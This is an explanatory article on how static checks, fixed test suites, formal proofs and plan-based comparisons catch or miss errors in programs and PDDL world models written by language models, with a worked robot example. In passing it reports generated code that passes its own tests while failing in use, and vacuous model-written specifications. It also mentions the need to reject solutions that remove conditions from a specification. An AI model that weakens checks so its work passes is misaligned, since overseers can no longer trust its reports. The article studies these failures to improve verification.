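# Static checks, fixed tests and adaptive tests for programs written by language models

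## What are static checks, fixed tests and adaptive tests?

Static checks, fixed test suites and adaptive tests are ways to find out whether a program does what its users want. A static check examines a program without running it. A fixed test suite runs the program on a list of inputs that someone chose before seeing the program, and compares each result with an expected output. An adaptive test also runs the program, but each new input depends on what the program has done so far. Programmers used all three long before language models existed. Knowing how far to trust them matters more now that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write whole programs from a description in plain English, because such a program can pass its checks and still behave wrongly once someone uses it.

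In *An Exploratory Case Study of LLM-Assisted Refactoring and Gameplay Feature Generation*, Wunderlich, Kleffmann and Lempert (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to add a feature to an endless runner, a video game in which the player tries to keep a running character alive for as long as possible. Hitting a car normally ends the run, but the new feature was meant to let the character jump onto a moving car and use it as a platform. GPT-4o wrote tests for the feature before writing the feature itself, and after six rounds of correction all the unit tests (short tests of single parts of a program) passed. But when the researchers played the game, the character still died trying to land on a car, or moved incorrectly.

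The tests did help with three of the six tasks the researchers set GPT-4o. These were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The tests caught features that had stopped working, and the corrected versions also worked in play. The other three tasks were new features, and only one worked. The car platform failed, and so did a power-up that shrinks the character, which passed its tests but interfered with jumping, sliding and weapons. The study covered one game and one fairly old model, with one attempt at each task, so it gives no failure rate for generated code in general. The failures do suggest that the trouble lies in fitting new features in with movement, collisions and timing in a running game, which unit tests capture poorly.

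### Running a program and responding to it

Static checks examine a program without running it. The simplest is parsing, which checks whether the program's text follows the grammar of its language. Type checking looks for operations on the wrong sort of value, such as multiplying a name by a date. A formal proof can go further and show that a stated property holds for every possible input.

A fixed test suite for a sorting function might contain the input 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3, along with a few hundred similar pairs. These pairs stay the same however the function behaves.

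Someone who plays a new game to look for faults is carrying out an adaptive test. If they see the character land awkwardly on a car, they might try again from further away, or jump off while the car is still moving. A program can also do this, as can a language model with access to the running code. Any such tester needs a way to decide whether a result is right, called a test oracle. Judging the result is harder when no one has written down the expected output.

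Checks differ in whether they run the program and in whether their inputs respond to what the program does. The word "static" can blur these two distinctions. For instance, *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) counts both parsers and fixed sets of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, as static validation. Comparing a program's output with a recorded trajectory requires running the program, but as with parsing, someone has decided in advance what to check.

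The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a check never runs the program, running it is an obvious improvement. But if a test suite misses an error because none of its inputs trigger it, running the same suite again will not help, and ten thousand more inputs of the same sort may not help either. Random inputs do not solve this by themselves, because a tool that ignores the results until the end cannot use them to choose its next inputs.

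### Behaviour-level errors, false passes and false alarms

A behaviour-level error shows only in what a program does when it runs, often only after several steps. *ByteSized32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023) reports examples from small text games about everyday tasks written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In one game, the player had to bury a box of treasure in a hole, but the soil had to go back into the hole before the box. In another, the player could carry water without a container. Neither mistake breaks a rule of Python, the language the games were written in, and the treasure problem appears only when someone tries the steps in their natural order. A careful reader might find such an error in the code, but only by working out what would happen when the program runs.

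A gate is a check that a generated program must pass before anyone uses it. A false pass is a wrong program that the gate accepts, like the car platform. A false alarm is a correct program, or correct behaviour, that the gate rejects.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how a false pass affected play in a board game. A language model wrote the game as a program from a rulebook with one rule missing. Some of the resulting programs agreed perfectly with a sample of randomly played games, which was all they had to do to pass. A game-playing program that relied on them scored about 35% against an opponent that used the full rules, compared with about 50% for an even match.

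The newest evidence shows both kinds of mistake. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of nine simple games into programs. Each model tried each game three times, giving 135 programs. All but one passed a mechanical audit, which checked that each program could run and was consistent with itself (for example, that its probabilities added up to one and that every action led to a state that existed). But when the researchers compared the programs with versions they had written themselves, following both for up to three moves and ignoring differences in names, only 28 matched exactly.

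Some of the rest are clearly false passes. In one game, the researchers' version has two levels of bid and the instructions rule out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 produced a program with four levels, which passed the audit even though anyone planning with it would consider strategies that aren't available in the real game. But a mismatch is not always an error, because the comparison also penalises sound descriptions that divide the same situation more or less finely. On some games all five models departed from the researchers' version, and Djaffal and colleagues think this is probably because those games can reasonably be described in several ways. Requiring exact agreement would therefore raise many false alarms.

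### World models

The programs in the last two studies are world models. The term has several uses in AI research, but here it means a program that defines which actions are possible in an environment and what each one changes. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can use a world model to plan without acting in the real environment. But because the planner relies on the model, even a good planner will produce bad plans if the model is wrong.

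Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, set out the standard definition. A planning problem consists of:

- a finite set of states, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- an initial state and a description of the goal;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T, which takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state, so that T(s, a) = s′.

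A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. Some world models replace T with probabilities, so the same action can lead to different states, as rolling a die does in a board game.

A world model can be an ordinary program. Those that Aguilar Martín studied are Python modules with separate functions that give the starting position, list the legal moves in any position, return the position after a move (the transition function), report whether the game is over and give the final scores. The other common form is a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a purpose-built notation that Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition, so that different planners could work on the same problems.

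PDDL describes a state as a set of facts, such as "box 1 is at L1". Each fact uses a predicate, a template like "at" with gaps for particular objects. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The domain file declares the predicates and defines the actions, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can serve many problems.

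### A robot that moves boxes

Take a robot with one hand that has to move boxes from a location L1 to another location L2. It can pick up a box, move between the locations and drop a box. In PDDL, the action for picking up a box looks like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - box ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?l) (robot-at ?l) (hand-free))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (at ?b ?l))
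               (not (hand-free))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any box and any location. To pick up a box, the robot must be where the box is and its hand must be free. Afterwards the robot is holding the box, the box is no longer at the location and the hand is no longer free. The complete domain has three actions and four predicates (at, robot-at, holding and hand-free):

| Action | What must hold beforehand | What becomes true | What stops being true |
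|---|---|---|---|
| pick | the box is at this location; the robot is at this location; the hand is free | the robot is holding the box | the box is at this location; the hand is free |
| move | the robot is at the old location | the robot is at the new location | the robot is at the old location |
| drop | the robot is holding the box; the robot is at this location | the box is at this location; the hand is free | the robot is holding the box |

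Suppose two boxes and the robot start at L1. The robot picks up box 1, moves to L2 and drops it, then moves back to L1, picks up box 2, moves to L2 and drops it. This plan takes seven actions, the fewest possible, because the robot can carry only one box at a time.

Suppose a language model wrote this domain correctly except for one small mistake. Here are three examples.

In Fault A, the drop action requires the robot to be "carrying" the box, but the domain declares only the predicate "holding". A PDDL predicate is just a name, so nothing connects the two, even though they mean the same thing to an English speaker.

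In fault B, the drop action lacks the effect that makes the hand free again. The robot can still deliver box 1 to L2, but afterwards the fact "hand-free" is missing from the state, even though the robot is holding nothing. No action can restore that fact, and picking up a box requires it, so the robot can never pick up another box.

In fault C, the pick action does not require a free hand. The robot can pick up box 2 while still holding box 1 and carry both to L2 in one trip, so the job takes five actions instead of seven. After the robot drops the first box, the model is in a state that makes no sense, because the hand counts as free while it is still holding the second box.

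Fault B forbids something the real robot can do, and Fault C permits something it cannot. Each fault is a single missing phrase, and the rest of the file reads normally.

### Where the contrast comes from, and why it matters now

The contrast between static validation and adaptive execution comes from research on generated world models between 2023 and 2025. Most systems of that period had a language model draft a world model, then checked the draft and had the language model repair it. What improved depended on the kind of check. Wang and colleagues returned error messages from the Python interpreter to GPT-4 up to three times for each of 96 games. The share of games that ran without errors, in an automatic search up to three moves deep, rose from 28% to 57%. The share that a person could win rose much less, from 30% to 38%. The interpreter reports crashes, but it does not detect errors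 in a game's logic, such as requiring the player to bury treasure in the wrong order.

Other groups tried other sources of feedback. According to Hu and colleagues, one system relied on corrections from people, another on software that validates PDDL files, and a third on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In 2025 Tantakoun and colleagues surveyed nearly 80 works on language models that write planning models. They found that these methods could produce files that parse and that a planner can solve, but it was still uncertain whether the files matched what people wanted. At the end of 2025, Hu and colleagues argued that checks specified in advance miss errors such as inconsistent state updates and unreachable goals. They built Agent2World, in which language models write new tests in response to the faults found in each program.

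World models are a small part of software, but the same problem arises wherever people rely on code they have not read closely, and such code is becoming more common. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Engineers still have to approve that code, and nobody has measured the share of AI-generated code for the industry as a whole.

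Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. They found that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, made code review a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents made programmers more productive, but part of the gain never reached the finished software.

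Some projects now involve too much new code for people to read all of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. To decide whether to trust it, Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million assertions, and on other copies of Claude told to find reasons the new code would fail. The test suite suited this job because the new version was supposed to behave exactly like the old one.

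Even so, the reviewers found bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the program asked a library to close a connection and freed the connection's memory immediately, although the library doesn't close the connection until a moment later. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. A copy of Claude that had seen only the changed lines found the mistake before the code became part of Bun.

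## What can a check that never runs the program establish?

Static checks range from simple grammar checks to mathematical proofs. The stronger ones can find more faults, but they need a more detailed description of what the program should do. The Python function below contains a mistake that shows the difference. Given a whole number n above 1, it should return the largest whole number smaller than n that divides n evenly. For 15, it should return 5.

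```
def largest_divisor(n: int) -> int:
    for i in range(n, 0, -1):
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
    return 1
```

The function counts down from n and returns the first number that divides n without a remainder. It should start at n − 1 instead. Every number divides itself, so the function always returns n, for example 15 when n is 15.

### From grammar to proof

A parser would reject a missing bracket, but it accepts this function. Name resolution then links each name to its definition. If the last line returned j, this step would find that j has no definition. A type checker can establish that the function always returns a whole number, but it would accept either 15 or 5 because both are whole numbers.

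A linter searches for patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as a variable that the program sets and never uses. It can guarantee only that the code contains none of the patterns on its list. Counting down from n is normal, so a linter doesn't flag it.

A static analyser goes further by working out which values each variable could have at each point in the program. It can prove that i always lies between 1 and n, and therefore that the function never divides by zero, whatever the input. No finite number of test runs could guarantee this. But the function's mistake doesn't cause a crash, so the analyser would not detect it.

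Symbolic execution works through the code with a symbol in place of a number, and records the conditions that lead down each path. A solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, then searches for an input that causes a stated kind of error. For this function, symbolic execution would show that the answer is n for every positive n, but it could report this as a fault only if someone had stated what the answer should be. Loops can also create an endless number of paths, so tools usually stop after a fixed number of steps and miss any fault that appears later.

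A formal proof has no such limit. The faulty function's result always divides n evenly, so a proof of that property alone would succeed. If the result must also be smaller than n, no proof is possible, which exposes the fault. But a function that always returns 1 could meet both conditions, so a complete specification must also require that n has no divisor larger than the result and smaller than n.

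The robot domain from the previous section has the same problem. In fault A, the drop action uses the predicate "carrying", which the domain never declares. This is strictly a name-resolution error, but PDDL parsers usually check names as well as grammar, so a parser will usually find it. The parser accepts fault B, where the hand never becomes free again, and fault C, where the robot can pick up a box when its hand is already full, because both files use only declared predicates in permitted places. Fault C would even be correct for a robot with a basket, which nothing in the file rules out.

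A proof can reveal both faults if someone supplies an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach. One suitable invariant is that the robot either has a free hand and holds nothing, or has no free hand and holds exactly one box. This is true at the start, and in the correct domain each of the three actions keeps it true, however many boxes there are. Fault B breaks the invariant because dropping a box leaves the robot holding nothing but without a free hand, and fault C breaks it because a robot that holds one box can pick up a second. Anyone can work this out from the text of the actions without trying any plans, but the difficulty is knowing which invariant to write.

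### Rice's theorem

Even with a clear statement of what programs should do, no tool can check all of them automatically. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published with a proof in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

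The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect checker for the property "returns 5 when given 15" could be used to find out whether any program M stops. The method is to write a new program that runs M, throws away the result and then returns 5. This new program has the property exactly when M stops, so the checker's answer would settle whether M stops. By Turing's result, no such checker can exist. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial property.

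An automatic analyser that always answers yes or no must get some programs wrong, by missing errors, raising false alarms or both. Type checkers usually raise false alarms. Many would reject a program for multiplying a name by a date, even if that line can never run. Symbolic execution with a limit on the number of steps tends to miss errors instead. A tool can avoid both kinds of mistake only if it sometimes answers "don't know", uses help from a person or handles a restricted set of programs.

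The theorem is about all possible programs, so a tool can still be right about most of the programs people write. The theorem also doesn't explain why faults B and C are hard to find. A basic PDDL problem has finitely many states, and a computer could in principle examine every one, but it would still lack a statement of what the real robot can do.

### How much static checks help generated code

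Compilers, which translate programs into a form that a computer can run, usually check grammar, names and types first. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps a language model pass these checks by applying them while the model writes. After each token (a word or part of a word), the tool works out whether the unfinished program could still become one that passes the type checker. If not, it discards the token and tries the model's next choice. In one example, a model was about to pass a number to a function that accepts only text. The tool blocked this, and the model converted the number to text first.

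Mündler and colleagues tried the method with six models on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It cut compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, but the share of programs that passed the problems' tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

The gain was small because compile errors caused few of the failures. Without the tool, only 17 of Qwen's 636 HumanEval programs (about 3%) failed to compile, while about 20% failed the tests. Most of its wrong programs had therefore already passed the type checker. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 557 wrong programs from six older models and also found that most compiled and ran.

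Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They applied the type constraint throughout and got fewer correct programs than with no constraint. Qwen's score on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 72.3% at the least random setting. The tool covers only part of the TypeScript language, so it sometimes blocks valid code. The model then has to continue in a way it would rarely choose, and it may run out of time before it finishes. Mündler and colleagues had used the constraint only on programs that failed to compile without it, which probably explains much of the difference. Blocking valid code seems to be the main problem, because a tool that covered the whole grammar of a language increased the number of correct programs, by from 2.5% for a large model to 54% for a small one.

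Parsing is a weak sign of correctness in planning domains too. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write PDDL for 101 domains, and returned syntax errors to them for correction up to three times. For DeepSeek-R1, the best model, the share of files that parsed rose from 72.3% to 89.1%. Each file was also scored out of 100 on how well its actions' preconditions matched a reference version, with penalties for missing and unnecessary preconditions and a zero for files that did not parse. DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 57.6 to 65.0 with the corrections. If the files that parsed at first did not change, they averaged about 80, while those that parsed only after correction averaged about 44.

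Syntax errors remain a popular form of feedback because they come with a location, which shows what the model needs to fix. *CVE2AP* (2026) describes a system that writes models of cyberattacks in PDDL. The system's automatic feedback covers syntax and whether a planner can find a plan, and the paper leaves errors of meaning to future work. Existing methods for judging meaning mostly give a verdict or a score, without identifying the part that needs to change.

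Errors that get past a compiler can be hard to notice even when the program runs. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, studied a system in which language models prepare machine-learning programs for small devices. Some scripts meant to process a dataset printed a success message and the name of a new file that they never saved. The system proceeded as if the file existed, and the next step failed when it tried to load it. In another case, a program for the device compiled without errors but read a colour sensor and never used the model.

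A static check could have caught the second error by looking for a call to the model. Morabito and Wu recommend this check and one that confirms each output file exists. Each is easy to write once someone has thought of the mistake it catches.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a static check, but it can establish facts about how a program behaves. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a tool called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it. A specification usually includes postconditions, which are conditions the result must satisfy.

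Until recently, writing proofs took too much labour for most projects, but language models are reducing that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for both a program and its proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, at least one of the nine succeeded on 82% of the tasks. The figure was 44% for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% for Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. The best single model succeeded on 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

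By 2026, models were solving harder problems. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the verifier's error messages back to the model for up to 20 attempts. The system succeeded on 92.7% of tasks where the program was already written and only hints for the proof were missing. It succeeded on 56.4% of 250 competition problems where it also had to write the program, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

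Proofs are also becoming possible for whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. To solve a project, an agent had to write all the missing code and prove every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects.

Breen and colleagues translated their 75 verified solutions to easy problems into Python and ran the original tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 32 passed, because the other 43 ran out of time or memory. The specifications defined correct answers but set no limits on speed, so a slow program could satisfy them. The translation into Python also caused some of the slowness.

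A proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. One of the specifications in Vero requires a new bank account to start with a balance of zero. On its own, this would permit a program that empties every other account whenever it opens a new one. For most of the projects, Ye and colleagues wrote several specifications for each function, which makes such gaps less likely. They also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed.

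A wrong program can pass verification when its specification is weak, even if the verifier makes no mistake. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

A specification can also leave out the result altogether. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used a method from an earlier study to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the HumanEval problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had proved facts such as that the program would eventually stop, but no general claim about its answers. The files contained some expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these are right during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

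A postcondition can be too weak to rule out wrong programs. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition, named "MaxCorrect", requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. Their own system requires each program to have a postcondition linked to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications probably don't explain every failure, since tests can contain mistakes too.

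The risk is greater when the same model writes both the specification and the program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that the proof then certifies whatever the model stated. AxDafny guards against this by rejecting any solution that removes a condition from the original specification. Another safeguard is to turn the postcondition into a small program and check whether it rejects outputs known to be wrong. This works well against conditions like "MaxCorrect", but it depends on someone choosing good test cases.

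Verification also rejects some correct programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, counts a correct program as a failure if the model cannot produce its proof. Such rejections may be acceptable for a system that controls a medical device, but they are harder to justify for a game that someone wants to try right away.

### Asking a language model to read the code

A language model can act as a static check by reading a program and judging whether it's correct. It doesn't need a formal specification, because it can compare the code with a plain English description and draw on general knowledge. For example, it might use knowledge of how robot hands work to detect faults B and C without being given an invariant. Rice's theorem still applies, so a model that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong.

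The first results for planning domains were poor. In early 2025, Hu, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to check generated PDDL files for semantic errors by comparing each file with its description. The model was right 55% of the time, close to chance, and identified only 45% of the faulty files.

Newer models do much better on some related tasks. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches (proposed code changes) meant to fix the same bug, and asked it to predict whether both would produce the same test results. The model could read the whole project but not run it. On 170 difficult pairs, it was right 78.2% of the time when it reasoned freely and 88.8% when it had to fill in a template that made it trace what would happen in each test. In one pair, the patches looked equivalent until the model traced a function called "format". The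 project had replaced Python's usual version with its own, which would crash on the values that one patch passed to it.

Accuracy reached 93.0% in a separate trial, where the model compared each patch with one known to be correct and could also read the tests. That is easier than judging a program from a description alone, so better models don't account for all of the improvement over the 2025 trial. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested language models on repairing faulty PDDL domains. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair tool. But its repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and just 6% in one domain.

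Reviewing code remains difficult even for models that can run it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that Claude 5.5 models accepted at least 45% of wrong patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running code may add little when the task is to write a fix. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code fixed 64.0% of a set of bugs when it could run code freely and 63.0% when it was told not to.

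## Why does a planner accept a wrong planning model?

A planner can expose errors that a parser misses, because it uses the planning model to search for a plan. But it searches within the model it receives and does not compare that model with the real world. If the model lets a one-handed robot carry two boxes, the planner can return a plan in which the robot does so.

### What planners and plan validators check

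A planner starts from the initial state in the problem file and finds every action whose preconditions hold there. For each one it works out the next state, by taking away the facts that the action makes false and adding the facts that it makes true. If del(a) and add(a) stand for those two sets of facts, the transition function is

T(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The planner repeats this from each new state until it reaches one that contains every fact in the goal. Searching blindly would take too long on large problems, so most planners estimate which states are closest to the goal and explore those first.

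A plan validator checks a plan that already exists. The usual tool is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL goes through a plan one action at a time, checking that the action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

If a plan fails, VAL suggests changes to the plan, not to the domain. Howey, Long and Fox make this limit explicit in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, where they ask whether a plan is valid "with respect to the domain model". VAL is good at catching bugs in a planner and mistakes in plans written by a person or a language model. But if a sound planner has just produced a plan from the same files, running VAL on it reveals almost nothing new about the domain model.

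### Errors that make a goal easier

Testing the robot domain with a single box does not reveal fault B, where dropping a box never frees the hand. The planner still finds the right plan, and VAL accepts it because the robot never needs its hand again. With two boxes, no plan exists, because only 12 states can be reached from the start and none of them has both boxes at L2. A planner can therefore detect fault B only on a problem that needs a free hand after a drop. Even then, it reports only that no plan exists and does not identify the drop action as the cause.

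Fault C, where picking up a box doesn't require a free hand, is harder to detect. With two boxes, the planner can return a five-action plan that carries both in one trip, and VAL accepts it because the faulty domain permits every step. The error makes the goal easier to reach, so checking only whether the problem has a solution won't reveal it. The correct seven-action plan also works in the faulty domain, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the impossible five-action plan.

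More test problems of the same kind wouldn't help detect a missing precondition. Removing a precondition doesn't change any action's effects, so any plan that solved a problem before still passes through the same states and reaches the goal. If an effect is missing, the result depends on the kind of effect. The table applies to domains like this one, where preconditions and goals only require facts to be true.

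| What the domain lacks | What happens to plans | Test problem that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition (picking up a box needs a free hand) | Old plans still work; impossible ones may appear | One that should have no solution |
| An effect that makes a fact true (dropping a box frees the hand) | Some old plans stop working | One that needs the missing fact |
| An effect that makes a fact false (picking up a box means the hand is no longer free) | Old plans still work; impossible ones may appear | One that should have no solution |

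A problem with an impossible goal could expose fault C. If the goal is for the robot to hold both boxes at once, no plan exists in the correct domain, but a two-action plan reaches the goal in the faulty one. To write this problem, though, someone has to suspect that the model might let the robot hold both boxes.

Forbidden plans can serve the same purpose. In the repair study by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, each forbidden plan specified which step must fail. A test for fault C could list "pick up box 1, pick up box 2" and require the second action to fail. These tests don't rule out every error. The study's conventional repair tool always produces a domain that passes every test plan, but its changes often differ from those that would undo the original errors. When several equally small repairs pass the tests, the tool chooses one arbitrarily.

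Despite this, planners are still commonly used to check planning models. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to verify that specifications can be executed. *DUPLEX* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the facts for a problem file. The system relies on the planner to report the problem as unsolvable if the model omits a critical fact. That works if the fact belongs in the initial state and the plan depends on it. But if the model leaves out half the goal, the planner solves an easier problem and reports no error.

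Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, used a stricter rule, counting a domain as valid for a problem only if the plan used every action in the domain. This can catch actions that the language model defined but failed to connect to the rest. The planner also caught broken planning models in four of five runs on a tyre-changing domain, where it found that the goal was unreachable. But both faulty robot domains would still pass, since moving a single box uses all three actions. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee a correct planning model.

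### Valid plans for the wrong problem

Errors in a problem file can get past a planner in the same way. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by giving language models a correct domain file and an English description of a task, and asking for the problem file. The tasks came from three standard domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A check that only required a plan to exist would have accepted nearly three wrong files for every correct one.

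Zuo and colleagues compared each file with a reference file to decide whether it was right. Comparing the text wouldn't work, because the same problem can be described in many ways. For example, the goal "both boxes are at L2" means the same as "both boxes are at L2 and the hand is free", since the robot can't be holding either box when both are at L2.

Their program turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and links from each fact to the objects it mentions. It then adds to the goal any fact that must hold whenever the goal does, such as the hand being free. It treats two files as equivalent if it can pair up their objects so that the graphs match exactly. The names of the objects and the order of the facts don't matter. If a description asks for a tower of three blocks without specifying which ones, the program accepts any three.

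Zuo and colleagues proved that this test is correct for two problem files that share a domain. It doesn't check the domain, so it couldn't detect fault B or fault C. The 24.8% figure also reflects some errors that have little to do with misunderstanding the task. Many files sorted objects into types, such as balls and rooms, in domains that don't use types. The test counts this as wrong, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types.

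Models newer than GPT-4o show a similar gap. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran generated problem files through a parser, a check against the domain, a planner and VAL. They also asked a language model whether each file matched its description. GPT-4.1 mini had one worked example to follow and up to two chances to correct each file. On tasks from Planetarium, 58.3% of its files passed every check and 41.7% matched the reference. A fifth of all files passed without matching. Rosa and colleagues found the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

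The gap was much larger for problems involving time or numerical quantities, where 73.3% of files passed and 6.7% matched. To match, these files also had to specify the same quantity to minimise or maximise, so a file could fail to match and still lead to a usable plan.

Adding a language model as a judge didn't solve the problem. When Rosa and colleagues read 24 of the files themselves, they agreed with the judge's verdict on only 13. The judge had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. These false rejections can do harm because the system then asks for a repair to a file that was already right. In one group of domains, the share of files matching the reference fell from 66.7% before repair to 56.7% afterwards.

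### Exchanging plans with a reference domain

Domain files need a different test, because two files can define the same action differently and still allow the same plans. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the plans themselves. They gave a planner the same problems in a generated domain and a trusted reference domain, and had it find up to 100 plans in each. They then used VAL to check whether the plans from each domain worked in the other.

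In the robot problem with two boxes, comparing only the shortest plans exposes both fault C and fault B. The correct domain has two shortest plans, depending on which box goes first. Both also work in the domain with fault C, but that domain has four shortest plans of its own, since the robot can pick up the boxes in either order and drop them in either order. All four fail in the correct domain at the second action, which shows that the domain with fault C is too permissive. With fault B, both plans from the correct domain fail at the fifth action, picking up the second box, so that domain is too strict.

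In a later study, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turned the exchange into a score. It is the average of two shares: the reference plans that work in the generated domain, and the generated domain's plans that work in the reference. Here is the result for the robot's shortest plans:

| Domain | Score with one box | Reference plans that work, two boxes | Its own plans that work in the reference, two boxes | Score with two boxes |
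|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Fault B | 1 | 0 of 2 | it has none (counts as 0) | 0 |
| Fault C | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |

With one box, both faulty domains get a perfect score. A failed exchange proves that two domains differ, but a successful one shows only that they agree on the plans and problems tested.

In the 2024 study, each test replaced one action in a working domain with a language model's version. The best of the seven models, LLaMA-2-70b, produced valid PDDL 94% of the time. In 43.6% of all cases the planner found no plan, so a solvability check would have caught the error. In 25.6% the planner found plans but the domain failed the exchange, and in 24.8% it passed. So about half of the domains that allowed a plan were wrong, and the planner alone did not detect this. The true share may be higher, because the study used only two simple problems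 per domain.

In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same idea on 30 drone domains, with tasks such as delivering goods and watering plants. With their best method, a planner solved 95.19% of the problems. But with every method they tried, plans from the generated domains worked in the reference domains less often than reference plans worked in the generated domains. Missing preconditions, as in fault C, would produce this pattern, but so would actions that don't make facts false when they should.

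The exchange is useful for comparing language models on a benchmark, but it can't be used to accept or reject a new domain, because it needs a correct version to compare with. *D-VAL* (2021) presents a tool that can prove two domains solve the same problems for any set of objects, but the tool also needs a second domain. *PDDLCoder* (2026) replaces the reference domain with a simulated environment that runs each plan. Someone still has to build that environment and get its rules right.

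Even a little knowledge of how a domain should behave can help to repair it. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on eight domains. In one kind, plan feedback, VAL runs a few good plans in the generated domain and reports any action that isn't possible and any plan that ends without reaching the goal. This can detect fault B but never fault C, because every good plan still works in the domain with fault C.

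Landmark feedback can detect domains that are too permissive. A landmark here is an action that every valid plan must include, or a set of actions from which every valid plan must include at least one. With two boxes, one landmark is moving from L2 back to L1, because the robot has to return for the second box. Fault C's five-action plan has no return trip, so the language model would receive feedback that the plan lacks a necessary step.

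Feedback raised the average exchange score of GPT-5 mini's domains from 54% to between 64% and 72%, depending on the method, and the number of perfect scores rose from 17 in 160 runs to between 27 and 35. DeepSeek's chat model gained much less, rising from 44% to at most 51%. For GPT-5 mini, landmarks alone worked about as well as landmarks and plans together.

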